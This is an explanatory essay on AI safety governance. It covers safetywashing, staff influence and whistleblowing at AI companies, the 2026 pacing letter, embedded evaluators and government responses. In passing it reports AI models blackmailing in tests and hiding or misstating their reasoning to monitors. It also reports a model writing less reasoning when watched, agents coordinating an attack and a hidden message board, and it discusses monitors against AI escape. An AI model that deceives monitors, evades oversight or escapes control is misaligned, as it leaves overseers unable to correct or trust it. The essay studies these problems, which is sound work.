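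Scores on two common tests of alignment with human preferences tracked capability closely. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which AI judges grade conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so MT-Bench was about as much a test of general ability as they were. A company could raise its alignment score by training a larger model and advertise this as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

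This is a serious problem for those benchmarks, but it does not show that all safety research is capabilities research under another name. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena mostly measure whether people like an answer, and neither tests whether a model would blackmail someone. A property that improves automatically with capability may also be well worth having, but it doesn't need a safety researcher to produce it. Ren and colleagues point to methods that made models harder to attack without making them generally more capable, and they warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

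A later paper, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), reports that Claude, working on its own, found training methods that improved benchmark scores on ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as violating people's privacy, without making the models less capable. Kutasov and colleagues' first experiments are a reason for caution, because a better score on a known test may not carry over to anything else.

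The correlation that worried Ren and colleagues persists. In December 2026, Kaplan published automated misalignment scores for four recent Claude models. IT之家 reports that the scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that the drop is hard to interpret because the models are increasingly aware of tests. Even a real improvement might not make the world safer, since a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does four times as much harm each time, the expected harm doubles.

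### Safer models or easier sales

Critics of safety research done inside AI companies say it mainly makes products sellable, and that it helps the companies recruit idealists and reassure legislators. The blackmail study partly fits this criticism. No business wants an email assistant that might threaten its staff, so Anthropic would have looked for a fix even if nobody there feared that AI could cause human extinction.

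But a purely commercial effort could have stopped much earlier. Training on scenarios like the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail close to zero, and Anthropic released the model. Kutasov and colleagues then showed that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had better training. Customers benefit from the better training too, though they would have had trouble noticing the difference. Safety researchers probably add most in cases like this, where a product already looks good enough to sell and someone has to keep looking for flaws.

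Defenders of working inside the companies reply that a safety method protects nobody until a company builds it into the leading models. This is true, but the method's inventor does not have to work there, as AI control shows. The companies do need enough skilled people to recognise a good idea from outside and make it work in their own systems.

Christiano's reasoning gives a stronger argument for inside work, although he chose to work outside. He thinks existing methods could probably be enough in principle, but that AI might still take over because companies apply them badly. Better theory does little to fix that, and most of the fixes have to be made where the companies train and run their models. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that there is much to apply. He argues that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with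 good behaviour, and that models from all the companies took part in the recent hacking incidents at similar rates, even though the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano accepts that much of the work is like this, but is more hopeful that it helps.

Outsiders are still better placed to contradict a company about its own models. Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces, cites a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that hacking by Claude was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retracted that claim.

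All this supports having good safety researchers at whichever companies lead, but it is a weaker reason to start another one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have unreleased models, training runs and safety teams. Anthropic's research justifies its existence only if its researchers would have achieved less at those companies, because they would have had less computing power, less freedom to publish or less influence over the next model.

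## How staff influence what a company does

A safety researcher who finds a fault in a new model seldom makes the final decision about what to do. Suppose she learns, a week before launch, that a model hides some of its reasoning. If the company's rules require her approval, she can block the launch herself. More often an executive decides but relies on her judgement, because few other people understand the tests. She can also try to persuade the engineers who built the model, who may have more influence over the executive than she does. If none of this works, she can get colleagues to protest with her, or threaten to resign.

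Managers can get around staff influence by rewriting an approval rule, consulting a less worried expert or waiting for a protest to pass. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. The protest led Google to let its contract lapse and promise not to build AI for weapons. But Palantir took over much of the work, and the Pentagon still got its system. Google dropped the promise in 2025.

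### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways gave poor service even though they had to compete with lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. The railways had public money to fall back on, so they could afford to lose those customers.

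When worried staff resign, an AI company's average estimate of the risk can fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20%, an average of 11%. If the three most worried resign, the average falls to 8%. The company has also lost the people most willing to argue, and their replacements will be people who applied despite knowing why the others left.

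Employees' complaints carry more weight if they might leave, since a manager has less reason to listen to someone who will stay whatever happens. The threat works if the manager believes it and if losing the employee would be worse than giving in. This gives people who build models more influence than people who test them, because losing a leading pretraining researcher may delay the next model, while losing a cautious tester might speed it up. Hirschman thought loyalty made complaints more effective, because people attached to an organisation stay long enough to argue, and others take notice when they finally threaten to leave.

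Hirschman also considered organisations that harm people who have left them. A researcher who resigns from an AI company is in as much danger from its models as before, so she may feel less able to leave as things get worse, and may stay in the hope of being useful in a crisis. Hirschman saw some sense in this, but he also described American officials who opposed the Vietnam War, stayed in government and became licensed dissenters, whose objections everyone could predict and discount. A safety researcher who can't name anything that would make her resign risks ending up in the same position.

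The blogger Scott Alexander uses a similar argument against telling all worried staff to quit. As Mowshowitz summarises it in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Alexander argues that without a pause, survival depends on the companies being full of people who take alignment seriously, and mass resignations would remove them. Mowshowitz disagrees, partly because he thinks people who quit and raise the alarm change minds outside the companies.

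### Ten people at a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, asks how much a few worried employees could do under bad conditions. He imagines a company that claims to care about AI risk, but where only ten of the staff take misalignment seriously. They have little political capital, and the company tolerates them only while that is easier than firing them.

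The ten could collect evidence of danger to persuade their colleagues, do alignment research, or install safeguards that make it harder for an AI to escape. Shlegeris concentrates on safeguards, which would have to be cheap and make no extra work for anyone else, or managers would remove them. For example, a second model could read the logs after copies of the company's AI write code and flag any attempt to copy the AI to an outside machine, without engineers having to change how they work.

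Such measures would fall far short of what Shlegeris would want from a careful developer, which is less than a 1% chance of escape in the first year of use. He still thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the danger substantially, and he wants every major company to have some people like this. Outsiders could help by inventing methods simple enough for those ten people to use. If the careless company was clearly ahead, more careful rivals could concentrate on safety research that the careless company could adopt.

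In the comments he adds that he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where many others would try to install reasonable safeguards anyway. By his argument, someone who builds safeguards has a reason to prefer the less careful company.

The main objection, from Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, is that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting it, though he allowed that reading logs afterwards might be manageable. He also doubted Shlegeris' guess that the ten could get 3% of the company's computing power. Ten people would be 1% of 1,000 researchers, and he would lower their share of computing power to about 0.3%, because their work needs less of it than building models does and matters less to the company.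 But he thought they could do useful work even with 0.3%.

The ten also have to be the right people. One commenter expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random, and a supporter of the argument conceded that some of the ten would need political skill that is unusual in the field. Others pointed out that the company might stop hiring worried people, or might use AI to do most of the work and run its most dangerous project with a small trusted group, in which case the ten might never find out about it.

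The argument is convincing for models that a cheap monitor can still catch misbehaving, but much less convincing for models that can fool the monitor. It also covers only people who work on safety. A pretraining researcher who shares the fears of the ten safety staff is their ally, but he also builds the systems they are trying to contain.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI's board had about as much formal authority as anyone could have over an AI company. It belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business and owed nothing to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members removed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave the staff no details.

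Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to all of them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four board members who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Altman was back within five days, and Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat.

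The threat to leave was about as strong as such a threat can be, because nearly all the staff joined it and all of them had somewhere to go. It shows that formal authority over an AI company is weak if the people who build the models can leave together. But the staff used their power to bring back a chief executive, and many of them had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A law firm's review later found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, though Helen Toner, who lost her seat on the board, said that Altman had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The episode is therefore poor evidence about how staff would react if a board stopped a model it considered dangerous and explained why.

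Sutskever also led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. The promise was less generous than it sounded, because if OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would be only 2% of it.

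Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team never received close to the promised 20% of computing power. Leike and Sutskever resigned that month. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Within two weeks, Leike had joined Anthropic.

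The Superalignment team had expertise, a public promise and a co-founder in charge, but other managers controlled the chips. The departures may have helped prompt OpenAI to set up a safety committee of its board later that month and, in September 2024, to give it the power to delay releases. But OpenAI had lost the two people best placed to argue for alignment research. In February 2026 it also dismantled its mission alignment team, which was meant to ensure that general AI benefits everyone, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

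Many employees leave more quietly. Shlegeris says that most of the people he knows who left AI companies over a lack of caution found the work unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Most have not criticised their former employers directly. Another commenter counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. An employee who leaves without explaining why puts little pressure on the company and can no longer raise her worries in its meetings.

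### Models held back in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, its first well-known act of restraint that year. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, explained the decision in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic had tried the model internally and with an even smaller group, and Graham said their feedback was "overwhelmingly clear". This looks like managers relying on expert advice. Graham also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make that version generally available, so the experts did not have to reverse a planned launch.

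A company that keeps a model internal is not always showing restraint. In August, Anthropic disclosed a stronger unreleased model, "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that staff used it "heavily" for coding, autonomous tasks, and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release. The same day, the company said its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

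OpenAI was the company slowing down that month, because it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), a source told Axios that the attack on Hugging Face had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about building larger models safely, and described "a lot of real concern" among researchers.

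According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. The testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it. The experts had enough influence to get time for more tests but could not stop the release when the results were inconclusive.

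In November Amodei announced the delay to pretraining. He said it would give Anthropic time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay is nearly half the lead. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic had also held back the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and limited internal use of one model while tests continued. Amodei called the delays costly. But smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

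The public knows little about who argued for these delays or whether anyone opposed them. Amodei said the training delay was a precaution and did not follow an incident. His staff may have influenced him, since Hubinger had warned publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. But Amodei was also asking Congress for laws to slow the whole industry, and a voluntary delay helps him make that case. Protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's offices the day its shares began trading, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

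The delay did not visibly cost Anthropic's shareholders anything. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread that weekend, so the rise may have had other causes. Either way, the episode is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if investors objected.

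### Staff who doubt the strongest models

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

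Some of Mills' sources thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic also mentioned the delay to pretraining, so it had made that decision before Mills' article appeared.

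The article is good evidence of a serious debate inside both companies. It is weaker evidence of how widespread the doubts were, because the sources were anonymous, Mills gives no figure for "many", and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter.

Anthropic is right that a model can be dangerous without being released, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and outsiders know less about a model that stays inside the company. Staff who want to reduce the danger therefore need a say in training and internal use as well as releases.

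### When a company should stop

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, thinks the answer depends on how strong the signs of misalignment are and on what a pause would achieve. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) was willing to contemplate a very long worldwide pause. He wrote that it should end only when it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and should resume before anyone went beyond that point. He thought decades of pauses and small advances might be right. This is consistent with his later view, because a worldwide pause gives everyone more time, while a company that stops alone may fall behind.

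A rough calculation shows how his two conditions fit together. Suppose Anthropic's presence at the frontier lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a worldwide slowdown would lower it by ten. Stopping would give up the one point for a chance at the ten, so it would be worthwhile if it had more than a 10% chance of causing the slowdown. Frightening evidence from Anthropic's own models would raise that chance, because other companies and governments would take its decision to stop more seriously. If the evidence showed that Anthropic's next model was itself likely to cause a catastrophe, stopping could be right even if nobody followed.

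Anthropic doubts that it could cause such a slowdown by stopping alone. In June 2026 it argued that a credible slowdown would need several well-funded companies in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026).

Waiting for signs of misalignment becomes less safe as models get better at hiding them. Astra's testers couldn't tell whether it was dangerous. A company that stops only on strong evidence of danger would continue in that case, while one that requires strong evidence of safety would stop. Anthropic's original safety framework came closer to the second rule. Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the framework's commitments, thinks such specific promises were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

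Amodei's promise to stop is very narrow. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But someone can think safe AI is possible without knowing how to build it. Hubinger's September post described Anthropic as being in roughly that position. The promise, taken literally, would let the company continue even then. Amodei also doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, or who would decide that it had changed.

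To make the promise binding, Anthropic could publish which test results would make it stop, such as a model that still deceives its testers after six months of attempted fixes. Someone who doesn't report to Amodei would need the power to decide whether the company had reached that point. Any weakening of the conditions could take effect only after a year, to prevent last-minute changes. Even these rules might fail if staff treated them as obstacles. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson argues that reform has to go beyond particular rules or laws and change the companies' culture.

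Anthropic's actions would be better evidence that it would stop than any wording of its promise. It has said it will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If it does so while a competitor releases a better model and Anthropic's share price falls, outsiders will have much more reason to believe the promise. Staff could also make the promise harder to break by agreeing in advance on what would make them leave. OpenAI's employees overturned a board's decision in five days by threatening to leave, but they all wanted the same thing, whereas Mills' sources cannot yet agree on whether the problem calls for a technical fix or an end to training.

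## Using an inside position to warn the public and slow development

Employees who cannot persuade their managers can still warn the public, as Coxon did when he left and Hubinger did while keeping his job. During 2026, some of their most senior colleagues also asked governments for ways to slow the whole industry, which no employee can do by improving one company.

### Why insiders' warnings carry weight, and why people discount them

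People at frontier companies work with models that outsiders have not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, relied on internal results when he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he strongly expects progress to continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. Other industries have misused their inside knowledge. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* describes a 2025 draft in which a state working group recalled how tobacco and energy companies had undermined evidence of risks they knew about.

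Insiders are also more believable when they speak against their own interest. American courts usually refuse second-hand statements as evidence, but they accept some that were so harmful to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. Pachocki wrote that no company, including his own, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Such admissions can be damaging. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

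Sceptics reply that a warning is also an advertisement, since a product that could threaten humanity must be very powerful. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) about two months before Anthropic listed its shares. He acknowledges that people have accused the company of hype and of regulatory capture, which means steering regulation to serve the firms it should restrain. The blogger Alberto Romero mentions the theory that the essay was marketing for the share sale, but he thinks Amodei is mostly honest, because Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to shape it.

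Anthropic's filing for the share sale gives the sceptics some support. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes its statement that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic postponed its next training run soon afterwards, so the statement may reflect its lawyers' caution more than its plans. But an investor who read both the filing and the essay had reason to think the essay would cost the company little.

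Marketing is a much better explanation for a chief executive's essay than for Coxon's resignation, and a warning that helps sales can still be true. Insiders' commercial interest is strongest when they say which laws they want, so readers have more reason to trust them on what their models have done than on how governments should respond.

### The right to warn

Until 2024, former OpenAI employees who criticised the company risked losing a great deal of money, because their contracts let it take back their shares. Altman said that OpenAI removed those clauses in May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

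The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Nanda signed it by name, and six others signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they feared involved no breach of the law. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked them to allow open criticism that didn't reveal trade secrets, and not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed.

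California wrote part of this into law in 2025 with SB 53. The law bars frontier companies from punishing staff who work on safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and must report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. These protections would probably not cover a pretraining researcher like Coxon, or a safety researcher who went straight to a newspaper.

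### The letter of July 2026

About a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. *Pacing the Frontier* says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the means to slow down together don't yet exist. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

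In the CNN article *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold described the letter as a request to slow development, but the signatories asked only for the ability to slow it later. They did not say how fast AI should progress, who should decide, or what evidence should trigger a slowdown. They wrote of capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and did not use the word "extinction".

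The number of signatories rose from 1,171 to more than 1,300. They included Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and, according to SmarterX, Sutskever and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces Andrew Trask's count from the evening of 28 July. Trask found 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, and used LinkedIn to estimate that these were about 10%, 3% and 2% of each company's staff. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Staff who didn't sign may still have agreed with the letter, since the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people and the staff totals include people outside research.

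The signatories disagreed about how urgent the matter was. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said survival required coordinating to slow it. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but said failing to plan for one would be negligent. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Business Standard reports that some signatories worried about rules that would favour a few large companies over smaller ones.

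OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Endorsing it was easy because the letter called only for developing tools for slowing down, which a company could support without slowing its own work.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei asked for more in September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment then, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development considerably since the summer, and because the attack on Hugging Face showed how a group of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar aims could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes that an extra year or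 two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend it on alignment.

In the first step of Amodei's plan, each company admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and examine how it trains its models. Competitors need this before they can trust one another's promises to slow down. Amodei compares it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, and said the steps need not happen strictly in order.

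In November, Amodei proposed five elements for an American law. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and would control the pace of frontier development as a whole. For the speed limit, the most novel element, he suggests a 60-to-90-day wait, which would allow AI at most four to six rounds of improving its successors in a year, however quickly it worked. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would allow up to 26.

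### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Tests before release can miss what happens during training. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* recounts how models at OpenAI had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training, which the company discovered only after the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator who could read the training records might have noticed sooner.

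By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

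Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will also do evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on a company's goodwill. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admits that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that this made it slower to contest their redactions.

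On 12 September, Altman promised evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes these agreements but considers them well short of that promise. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to judge whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

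Weeks before it signed these agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. SB 53 would probably not have protected conversations with outside evaluators, because it covers reports to officials and to people inside the company. That is a serious gap if evaluators, who rely on employees to tell them where to look, are to become the main check on AI companies.

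Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei's plan in September, but neither xAI nor Google appears to have let in embedded evaluators by early December.

### Pachocki's limit on text prediction

A speed limit needs a measure of how capable a model is. On 22 November Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, so the model typically gave the right token a one in four chance. Perplexity is the inverse of this figure. Here it is 4, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

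OpenAI published the logarithm of this number, or log-perplexity, for its own models, and Microsoft later published a figure for one of its models. The table combines scores from Mowshowitz and from Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), converted on the assumption that the logarithms are natural.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
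| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began producing ground-breaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects more transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly appear when this score improves. He wants developers to agree not to cross a set limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he has not specified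 the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses Pachocki himself sees in perplexity as a measure. Companies test their models on different texts, and perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and close to that score a tiny improvement might bring a large gain in ability. Perplexity also does not capture what a model gains after pretraining, including from reasoning step by step.

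This last weakness is serious. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, as any workable limit would have to do.

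Even without a limit, publishing the scores lets outsiders see how quickly pretraining is improving. Microsoft's figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because both companies used the same test set and divided text into tokens the same way. Anthropic had not published its scores when Mowshowitz wrote. He wants it to, but says securities law may make this risky so soon after its share sale.

### How governments responded

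American politicians were working on AI rules before the July letter. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how, in the first days of June, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, two members of Congress had a bipartisan draft bill, and OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation. The warnings and the summer's hacking incidents then brought more scrutiny. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the incidents in September, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of the industry.

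Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down. Romero quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors.

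The accord gave evaluators some political backing, and OpenAI cited it when announcing its four agreements. But none of the accord's four measures limits how fast companies may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused Trump of not taking the dangers of AI seriously, NDTV Profit reports.

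China's first response was also hostile. According to Romero, Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. The two governments nevertheless set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents that September. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). This is more cooperation than the rhetoric suggested, but none of it limits the speed of development.

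The companies also face a legal obstacle at home. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

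*Coordinated pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, that developer pauses some of its work and other developers pause related work until adequate safeguards are in place. Developers could do this voluntarily under public pressure, by agreement with each other, through a shared auditor, or because the law required it. An agreement between competitors is the most vulnerable to a lawsuit and a legal requirement the least, so the subscribers' suit strengthens Amodei's case for legislation.

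### Too weak, or too good for the leaders

Some critics think pacing AI development is far from enough. They argue that if current methods cannot make superintelligence safe, slower progress only postpones disaster unless someone uses the time to find better methods. They want governments to ban the most dangerous research, for example through an agreement led by the United States and China to cap the size of training runs and track the chips that could be used to exceed the cap.

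Connor Leahy and Gabe also criticise advocates who would like AI progress to stop, decide that this is infeasible, and then publicly ask only for what sounds reasonable. The July letter is open to this objection. Mowshowitz praises its organisers for leaving out the full scale of the threat, because that let more people sign. But a senator who read only the letter would not learn that some people at these companies think AI may well kill everyone. Hubinger's September post was more useful to such a reader, even though it had one author and no proposal.

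Other critics fear that pacing would protect the companies that propose it. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would reassure Anthropic more than a start-up trying to catch up. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller companies were already unhappy in August that the government was keeping its AI rules private after meeting the largest ones. The effect on competition would depend on the rule. Expensive audits burden small companies most, unless the law exempts them. A cap on capability restrains the leaders first, and everyone else can keep improving until they reach it.

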